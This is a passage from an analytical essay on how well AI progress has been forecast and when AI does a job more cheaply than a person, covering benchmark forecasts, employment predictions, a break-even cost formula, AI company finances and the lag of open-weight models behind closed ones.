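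In 2025 the institute set up a standing panel of 339 experts, who make new forecasts every month alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. AI passed both figures more than three years early.

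In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI model could complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of work for a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR, the research organization behind the measure, reported a model at 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

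### A fairer test

Some of these comparisons exaggerate how cautious forecasters were. In 2026, a forecast of a test score for 2030 can already be proved too low if AI has passed that score, but it can't be proved too high until 2030. Comparisons of parity dates instead exaggerate how optimistic forecasters were, because the most optimistic dates arrive first.

Forecasts for a single date that has passed avoid both problems. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the state of AI a year later, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results.

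| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real software problems solved | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
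| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were quite good, with two almost exact, two too low and one too high. But these were not typical forecasters. Most had heard of the survey through a newsletter or social media account about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even they underestimated revenue by almost half. Many had assumed that it would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold. They overestimated public concern, in some cases because they expected AI to disrupt the job market.

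Todd gives two reasons the forecasts were too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly test scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

FrontierMath shows how much this matters. The best score rose by 39 points in 2025, from 2% to 41%, and another 39 points would have brought it to 80% by the end of 2026. But scores on such tests tend to follow an S-shaped curve, with the odds of solving a problem growing by a steady factor. The odds rose 34-fold in 2025, from 0.02 to 0.69, and another 34-fold rise would bring the score to 96%, which is close to what happened. The method is sensitive to its starting point, though. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% soon after the survey began, and a forecaster who started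 from that score would have predicted only 60%.

### Jobs and office work

Forecasts about employment have done worse. A forecast of mass unemployment, however unwelcome, can still be too optimistic about the technology. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

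The forecast runs to 2030, and the word "could" makes it hard to prove wrong. But Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, sees no sign yet that it is coming true. Unemployment has not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than among other workers. McCrory also does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027.

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI eliminated a net 16,000 jobs a month over the past year, mainly affecting young and entry-level workers (华尔街见闻's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026)). The American labor force is about 170 million people, so unemployment of 10%, Amodei's lower figure, would put roughly 10 million more people out of work. At 16,000 jobs a month, that would take half a century. For it to happen by May 2030, AI would have to eliminate jobs about fifteen times as fast from now on.

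Several executives have changed their forecasts. 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had been roughly right about the technology but very wrong about its social and economic effects. The share of chief executives who expected AI investment to cause large layoffs fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. Ford's Jim Farley had predicted that AI would replace nearly half of American white-collar workers, but Ford has since hired hundreds of engineers, partly to check the work of its automated tools.

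The executives' motives may have changed along with the evidence. David Autor, an economist at MIT, suggests that they may have noticed that the labor market had not collapsed, or realized that saying your product will destroy the economy is bad for business. In May 2026 Amodei argued that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. Employment would then hold up only if customers wanted about ten times as much of the work. A month later he again warned of lasting job losses.

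Altman had also expected AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, along with Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. It also marks a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as a miss. Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, which refutes his advice but doesn't measure whether AI reads scans better than people do.

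Only one of the five forecasts the site has settled came true: that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had taken that side of a bet against Paul Christiano, who was too pessimistic about AI in this case but lost his robotaxi bets by being too optimistic. The site picks "the loudest public predictions", so their 20% success rate is no guide to AI forecasts in general.

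A more careful forecast, the nonprofit AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that general-purpose assistants would struggle to win users that year while coding agents began to transform programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged both predictions roughly right in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, though they were grading their own work. Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025.

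Revenue like this shows that customers find AI useful, but not that AI has reached cost parity. AI companies can beat revenue forecasts while selling below cost, and customers may be buying AI to help their staff rather than replace them.

### How far off were the optimists?

Todd judges that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, because what they predicted within six months usually happened within six to 18. But 18 months is three times as long as forecast. NIF was late by about the same proportion, taking 18 years to ignite its fuel instead of about six. AI executives' errors look small because their horizons are short. If delays grow in proportion to the horizon, an ability that an executive promises within five years will take five to 15 years. No one can check this yet, because few of the longer forecasts have come due.

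*AI 2027* was also too fast overall, though not by much. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75%. At 75%, an event that the scenario places a year ahead takes 16 months, which narrowly fails the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

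Short-term forecasts about AI aren't always accurate either. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, most of which covered the following twelve months. It rated 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

We can't yet tell whether forecasts of human-level AI are right, but we can measure how the predicted dates have shifted. Individual forecasters mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026). By contrast, the expected date of fusion power became decades later between the 1990s and the 2010s.

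The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thinks there is an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If they do agree, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050. The panel's definition requires AGI to outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work but allows it to cost up to five times as much as they do, so cost parity could come later even if the 2050 date is right.

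### Which past technologies does AI resemble?

The panel's experts think AI's impact by 2040 will most likely be comparable to that of electricity, with agriculture the next most likely comparison. The technology analyst Benedict Evans calls AI "only the biggest thing since the iPhone" (Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*). These comparisons describe the size of AI's impact, which is a poor guide to its timing. Electricity took decades to transform factories, while smartphones spread through rich countries in about ten years.

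Unit size, design complexity and the need for customization are more useful for predicting how fast costs will fall, and the predictions differ for different parts of AI. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Part of AI | Unit size | Complexity | Customization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trained model | Tiny: a single request | High, but the developer can replace the whole model at once | Low |
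| Training a new model | Large: one run can occupy a data center for months | High | Low |
| Chips | Small, made by the million | Very high, especially the factories | Low |
| Data centers | Large, but full of identical parts | Moderate | Moderate: power, cooling and permits differ by site |
| Fitting AI into a workplace | One employer or department at a time | High: records, software, rules and staff depend on one another | High |

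The cost of running a model looks even easier to cut than the cost of making solar panels, because a developer can test a change on millions of requests and know within days whether it saved money. A very complex product can still get cheap if its makers sell huge numbers of identical copies, as happened with chips.

Data centers are more like power stations, and they could slow the rest. The median expert on the panel expects AI to use 7% of American electricity by 2030, about seven times its share in 2025. Companies would have to build data centers and power supplies very quickly for that to happen. Workplaces are like geothermal plants, because each one is different. A hospital's records and rules differ from a bank's, and often from another hospital's.

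### Solar panels or self-driving cars?

The case for comparing AI to solar power and computing rests mainly on prices. According to CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, OpenAI's Dane Vahey said that the price of AI models had fallen by 99% in 18 months, a drop that took solar power almost 40 years. If so, the price of AI halved every 12 weeks, compared with every six years for solar. Forecasters underestimated solar power because they assumed that a long trend was about to slow, and Todd made a similar mistake about AI.

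Skeptics can reply that the figure comes from a company that sells AI, and that a model is only part of what a customer needs, just as a solar module is only part of a solar power system. An employer also pays to connect the model to its own records, check the output and correct mistakes. If those costs fall slowly, a 99% cut in the model's price may barely change the cost of the finished work.

AI's trends are also short and erratic. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, solar costs typically differ from their trend by 15% a year. AI revenue in 2025 was nearly double what the previous growth rate implied. If AI prices typically differed from their trend by about 50% a year (a K of 0.5), a forecast from three years of data would be wrong by a factor of about six after five years. Extending the trend might still be the best available method, but it could not give a reliable date for parity in the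 2030s.

One reason to compare AI to self-driving cars is the gap between doing most of a job and doing all of it. McCrory points out that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's database, and that complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its errors. Waymo faced the same gap, and its cars still call on remote staff. Waymo also has to prepare for each new city, much as an AI supplier has to adapt to each new employer.

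Those who expect faster progress have a good answer to part of this. A taxi that can handle 95% of a journey still needs a driver, but an assistant that can do half of an accountant's tasks is already worth paying for. That revenue funds further improvements while the harder tasks remain unsolved, whereas robotaxi companies had to spend for years before they had many paying passengers. A new model also improves the service for every customer at once. Driving mistakes can kill, whereas a mistake in a draft can be corrected before it does any harm.

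This explains why AI companies have earned so much so early, but it is weaker evidence that AI will replace whole jobs soon. Someone still has to find the mistake in the draft, and if an employer pays a person to do that, AI has not replaced the whole job. The cost of checking will vary by occupation. Programmers can run automatic tests on much of their code, so prices and use in programming may follow the pattern of computing. In work such as radiology, where errors are rare, serious and hard to spot, Waymo's slow progress from demonstration to service is probably the better guide.

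## When does AI do a job for less than a person?

A company that gives a task to AI pays for computing, for someone to check the result and, if the result isn't good enough, for someone to redo the task. AI reaches cost parity on a task when these costs add up to no more than the cost of having a person do it from the start.

### The break-even point

Suppose the AI tries every job first, a person checks the result, and a person redoes each failure from scratch. Let a be the cost of running the AI, v the cost of checking, h the cost of having a person do the job, and p the AI's success rate. The average cost of a finished job is

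a + v + (1 − p)h

The company pays for the AI and the check every time, but for human work only when the AI fails. A person working alone costs h, so the AI is at parity if the total is no more than h. This simplifies to

a + v ≤ ph

The right-hand side is the human work that the AI saves on an average job. Suppose a job costs $100 by hand, and checking the AI's work takes 20 minutes at $60 an hour, or $20. If the AI succeeds less than 20% of the time, it isn't worth using even if it is free.

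Checkers also miss errors. Let m be the chance that a job is faulty and the checker misses it, and L the damage it does on top of the cost of redoing it later. The condition becomes a + v + mL ≤ ph. If the AI fails at 59% of jobs and the checker misses one failure in twenty, about 3% of jobs go out faulty. At $500 of damage each, they add about $15 to the average cost per job. People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would count only the extra damage from using AI.

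In other ways the formula is biased against AI. A person can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again, and a customer may pay extra to get the result in an hour rather than a week. Letting the AI try a second time may also be cheaper than human work, although the AI is more likely than average to fail at a job it has already failed once.

Employers also have set-up costs, such as connecting the AI to their records and training staff. A set-up cost of $50,000 adds $50 per job if spread over 1,000 jobs, but only 50 cents if spread over 100,000. Such costs were the main expense in an earlier study by Svanberg and colleagues of tasks that depend on vision, such as inspecting products. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) estimated that, at the prices of the time, automation would save money on tasks that made up only 23% of the wages American employers spent on such work. That estimate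 is now mostly of historical interest because it assumed that developers would adapt a vision system to each task, whereas a general-purpose model can take on many tasks from written instructions.

### Testing AI on freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) provide a realistic value for p in *Remote Labor Index*. They gave AI agents projects that professionals had already completed, including product designs, architectural drawings, video games and data analysis. They collected 550 past projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, then discarded many and added a few from elsewhere, leaving 240. They published ten of these and kept the rest private so that developers could not train AI on them.

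Each project consists of the client's brief, any files that came with it, and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average was 28.9 hours and $633. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

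In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, produced work that passed evaluation on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of AI submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

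Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high-effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. The next table applies these rates to a job that costs $100 for a person to do and $20 to check.

| Success rate | Human work saved | Most the AI can cost at parity |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | $2.50 | No cost is low enough |
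| 21% (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra) | $21 | $1 |
| 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | $41.30 | $21.30 |

In 2025 a company would have lost $17.50 per job even if the AI were free. At a 21% success rate, it could break even only if the AI cost almost nothing. Doubling that rate raises the break-even cost of the AI about twentyfold, so steady improvement in AI can make a task economical quite suddenly.

The result depends heavily on the $20 for checking. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average, which would cost $11.40 at $60 an hour, but they had the professional's version to compare with, and a real client would not. If checking cost $40, Fable 5.2 could cost at most $1.30 and still reach parity.

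### What an average hides

AI can reach cost parity on some tasks long before it does on the average task, provided employers can tell beforehand which tasks those are and use AI only for them. Suppose an average success rate of 41% came from two kinds of work, with the AI succeeding 90% of the time on 40% of the jobs and 9% of the time on the rest. If each attempt cost $21, using the AI for every job would save almost nothing. Using it only for the first kind would cut the cost of those jobs from $100 to $51 each ($21 for the AI, $20 for checking and $10 for redoing failures).

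Mazeika and colleagues' measure of savings, autoflation, assumes this foresight. It is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing the whole set of projects. For each project they use the lower of the professional's cost and the AI's, and they count the AI only where it succeeded. This leaves out the cost of checking and of failed attempts. If every job cost $100 by hand and $10 by AI, a success rate of 41.3% would give autoflation of 37%. A company that had to check every job and pay for the failures would save only 11%.

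The automation rate also gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $10,000 animation. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects made up 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). If newer models also do better on cheap projects, 41.3% overstates the share of spending that AI could replace.

Whether AI does a job for less than a person depends as much on the person's pay as on the job's difficulty. The index's projects cost about $22 per hour of human work, whereas a software engineer in another set of tests cost $120 per hour. An AI that cost $30 for each hour of work it replaced would be too expensive for the index's projects but could save money on the software engineering. Forecasters who predict that AI will be cheaper than people by some year therefore have to specify which people they mean.

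Finally, Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and they acknowledge that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than people at such work. They also left out back-end programming because evaluators could not easily judge it on a web page. AI is relatively strong at programming, so this omission probably lowers its score.

### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

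Forecasts of falling AI costs often confuse three amounts: the price per token, the customer's cost per completed task, and the provider's cost of supplying the service. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text typically a little shorter than a word. The customer's cost per completed task also depends on how many tokens the AI uses and how often it fails. If the price per token halves but an agent uses four times as many tokens, the customer pays twice as much per attempt. The provider's cost may be higher or lower than what the customer pays.

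The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very fast. In 2025 Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching given scores on six tests over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, halving about every ten weeks. For other scores, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls came in the most recent year of data, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

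Other ways of measuring give slower declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Prices halved every 1.1 years within the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years within the middle tier. Quality probably explains the gap between these figures and Epoch AI's, because a cheap model today can do far more than a cheap model of three years ago. *The Price of Progress* cites estimates that the cost of getting one correct answer, which takes failures into account, fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of math problems but only about threefold a year on another.

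An employer benefits from these declines only if an older model's ability is enough for the job. The best models can become more expensive. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 at twice the price of Anthropic's previous flagship, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) warns that much of the progress on tests has depended on costlier models, so test scores can be misleading about what a dollar buys.

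The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar argument about agents in December 2025, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* METR's tests show AI completing increasingly long software tasks, but over seven years the models also became 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Ord therefore used a METR chart to estimate what AI costs per hour of human work it replaces, based on tasks at which each model succeeds half the time.

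The models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at the task lengths where they are most economical, compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks.

A 45-minute task costs $90 by hand and about $10 with GPT-5. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time, it saves an average of $45 of human work per attempt, so by the parity formula it is cheaper than the engineer if checking costs less than about $35. A two-hour task costs $240 either way, but at the same success rate GPT-5 saves an average of only $120 of human work. It is then too expensive even if checking is free, although its hourly cost is the same as the engineer's.

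Ord calls the evidence that hourly costs are rising "moderate" and lists several weaknesses. The chart covered few models, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that may have been several times too high. If GPT-5 cost a third of METR's estimate, the two-hour task would leave $40 for checking and could be at parity. Other analysts of METR's data have concluded that AI's cost relative to human work has not risen as models have improved. The dollar figures are also out of date, since all these models are more than a year old. But Ord's main point, that AI may be able to do a task before it can do it economically, holds whichever way the trend goes.

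Long tasks are also harder to get right, because they offer more chances to fail. METR reported in spring 2026 that one model could complete tasks of about three hours 80% of the time. Suppose the risk of failure is the same in every three-hour stretch of a longer job, and an engineer costs $120 an hour.

| Length of job | Cost by hand | AI's success rate | Human work saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | $360 | 80% | $288 |
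| 12 hours | $1,440 | 41% | $590 |
| 24 hours | $2,880 | 17% | $483 |
| 48 hours | $5,760 | 3% | $162 |

The saving in human work peaks at jobs of about 13 hours and then shrinks, while the costs of running the AI and checking its work keep growing. A company would do better to divide a 24-hour job into eight stages and check each one. It would save about $2,300 of human work instead of $483, though it would have to pay for eight checks. This works only if the job divides neatly, and the figures assume a constant risk of failure, while real risks will vary. Even so, how a company organizes the work may matter more than the price of the model.

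Once AI is cheap to run, further price cuts do little to bring parity closer. Suppose the $100 job again needs $20 of checking, and the AI costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 41.3% of the time. The average job then costs $83.70, made up of $5 for the AI, $20 for checking and $58.70 for a person to redo failed attempts. Making the AI ten times cheaper would save $4.50, while either halving the cost of checking or raising the success rate by ten percentage points would save $10. A forecaster who extrapolates from token prices is therefore projecting the smallest of the three costs.

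### Do today's prices cover the costs?

Parity at today's prices may not last if AI companies are selling at a loss. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) compares current prices to the low prices and free shipping Amazon used to build its customer base, and argues that AI companies will eventually have to charge enough to make a profit. The companies' accounts for the third quarter of 2026 are mixed.

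| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock pay | 15% | −109% |
| Operating loss including stock pay | $0.6 billion | About $13.5 billion |
| Operating costs per dollar of revenue | $1.03 | About $2.35 |

Anthropic's prices came close to covering its costs in the third quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), citing a filing for the company's stock market listing, reports an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic mainly blamed computing capacity bought on expensive short-term contracts. The costs also included $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity, without which it would have made an operating profit. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting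 charge on convertible notes and had nothing to do with serving customers.

OpenAI's prices did not cover its costs. It reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. Its adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Revenue grew faster than the loss, so OpenAI lost less per dollar of sales than before. In 2025 it spent $34 billion to earn $13.07 billion, or $2.60 per dollar of revenue (Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

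A company-wide loss doesn't mean each task loses money. OpenAI also pays to serve free ChatGPT users, and both companies spend heavily on developing their next models. Epoch AI tried to separate the cost of running GPT-5 from the cost of creating it, and concluded that together they probably exceeded what the model earned. It added that the research behind GPT-5 would also help OpenAI build later models, so charging all of that research to GPT-5 is a little unfair.

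In the long run, prices still have to cover development costs. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*). A company that stopped developing new models to save money would soon lose most of its customers, unless its rivals stopped too.

To cover all its costs at its present sales, OpenAI would have to charge about 2.35 times as much. In the example of the $100 job, where the AI may cost up to $21.30, an AI that costs $9 or less today would stay within that limit after such an increase. If it costs $15 today, its cost would rise to about $35, and a person would be cheaper. Possible price increases therefore matter most for tasks that are barely at parity now.

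An early loss on sales is poor evidence either way about whether a product will eventually cover its costs. According to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic earned about 40 cents in early 2025 for each dollar it spent on computing, including the training of new models. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08. Cultured meat also sold at a loss at first, and six years later it still costs more than ordinary meat.

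Anthropic's costs could still exceed its revenue. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months (Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026)). At the third quarter's rate, its revenue is $68 billion a year. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup its computing spending. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter but by 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter would still be more than enough if it lasted, because revenue would increase almost fivefold in a year.

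Anthropic's infrastructure commitments could push its prices down as well as up. Anthropic expects its long-term capacity to cost less than the short-term capacity it now rents. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 70% of the main infrastructure contracts, by value, cannot be canceled. If demand falls short, Anthropic will be paying for computers it doesn't need, and it would lose less by selling time on them at low prices than by leaving them idle. Customers would then get low prices at investors' expense, at least until the contracts ended or the company ran out of money.

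Competition also makes it hard to raise prices. Price cuts on new models and discounts for large customers reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, Nolan reports. A customer who objects to a price increase can switch to another provider or use an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable computers can run. The price of AI good enough for a given job therefore depends partly on how soon other developers can match its quality.

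## How quickly do AI capabilities spread once they exist?

Rival developers usually match a leading AI model's test scores within months, while employers can take years to reorganize their work around it. A forecaster therefore has to specify which kind of spread they mean. A capability can spread from the leading developer to its rivals and to open-weight models, or from an expensive system to a cheaper one. It can also go from being available in a product to being used every day in ways that change how much people produce, which usually takes longest.

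### From the leader to open-weight models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that the best open-weight model in early December 2026 was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, that puts old and new models on one scale. The lag is how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

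The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Figures from release day therefore show the lag at its shortest and understate the average. If a new open-weight leader appeared every 100 days and was always 64 days behind on release, the average lag would be 114 days.

Raschka's method is also backward-looking. The leading closed model in December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and no one knows how long open-weight models will take to match that score. It could take much longer than three months if Fable 5.2 depends on something that rivals find hard to copy.

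Other researchers have measured the lag in different ways. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's general index, which combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Two estimates concern hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses tests that AISI ran itself, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index built from public tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a result for judging photos of furniture assembly.

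| Ability and date of estimate | Lag of the best open-weight model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General, May 2026 | 4 months on average since January | Edwards and Emberson |
| Task length, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking, short tasks, July 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Hacking, simulated networks, July 2026 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
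| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

The lag seems to be longer for hacking than for general ability, especially for attacks with many steps. An attack on one of AISI's simulated networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the results from its 70 short tasks, because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it can't keep to a long plan, rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

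A model can score far below the leaders and still be only months behind them. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 32.2% on a test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). By September another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks on its own, something the best closed models first did in April.

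Whether open-weight models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking is unclear. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 in July 2026, but Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from three months to four. Mozilla estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 for closed ones. The best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can, so open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. That seems unlikely, because open-weight developers progress quickly partly by copying methods that the leaders have already shown to work, and they would lose this advantage once they caught up.

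### Why the measured lag can mislead

These lags measure the time between public releases, but a developer has a model for some time before the public does. Suppose a closed developer tests a model for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight developer releases a matching model three months after that release, following one month of testing. The open-weight developer reached that capability six months after the closed developer did.

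The measured lag probably understates the leaders' technical advantage. American companies tend to take months to release their models, and Chinese developers use that time to keep improving their own scores, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Edwards and Emberson also warn that unreleased models make the gap look smaller than it is. The measured lag is still the right figure for a customer or a criminal, since neither could use the closed model before its release.

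The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, 71 days behind the closed leaders, a gap that goes back to the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the newsletter SemiAnalysis, which averaged four tests, found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. An estimate of three months from one index is therefore approximate.

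Some errors make open-weight models look worse than they are. For example, AISI did not adjust its test set-up to suit them and thinks it slightly underestimated their capabilities.

### From an expensive model to a cheap one

Anyone can download Amazon's Ergo model, but few people own a computer that could run it. Its 1.1 trillion parameters have to fit in memory, and they take up 550 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory.

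Smaller models eventually match the scores of the best models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from six to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions in December 2024. By July 2025 an LG model scored 74% with only 32 billion parameters, which fit in 16 gigabytes. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. The estimate is also more than a year old.

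People who rent computing power can save money sooner. AISI reports that on hacking tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. That 45-fold difference is much larger than the usual fall in AI prices over five months. But the comparison leaves out every task the cheaper model sometimes failed, which are presumably harder. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in the tests, cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for the closed model it matched.

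### From availability to higher output

More than a billion people use AI, but most of the world's work is still done without it. In the third quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue at a rate of $108 billion a year. Even if all of it came from the United States, it would be less than 1% of the roughly $15 trillion that American employers pay their workers each year. Revenue is an imperfect measure of use because many people use free versions and a cheap answer can save hours of work.

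AI is already routine in some professions. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialized AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They use language models for tasks such as reading the literature, writing and coding. This shows how common the tools are, but not how much more research biologists get done with them.

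Low use of AI sometimes reflects the limits of the models rather than slow adoption by employers. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether they could automate its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the answer was "not yet". Few organizations are better placed to adopt AI, so in this case the constraint was what the models could do.

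Programming offers the best evidence on output, because software companies record every change to their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share the firm later had to undo did not rise.

The study shows that a determined employer can quickly change how its programmers work. It is weaker evidence of how much useful software they produced, because a developer who must submit twice as many changes can split each one in two, and a change can stay in the codebase without being worth making. The firm was also unusually committed to AI, so typical employers will probably see smaller gains.

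Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A bottleneck could explain the gap between code and releases. Suppose coding makes up a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes it k times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

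1/(1 − s + s/k)

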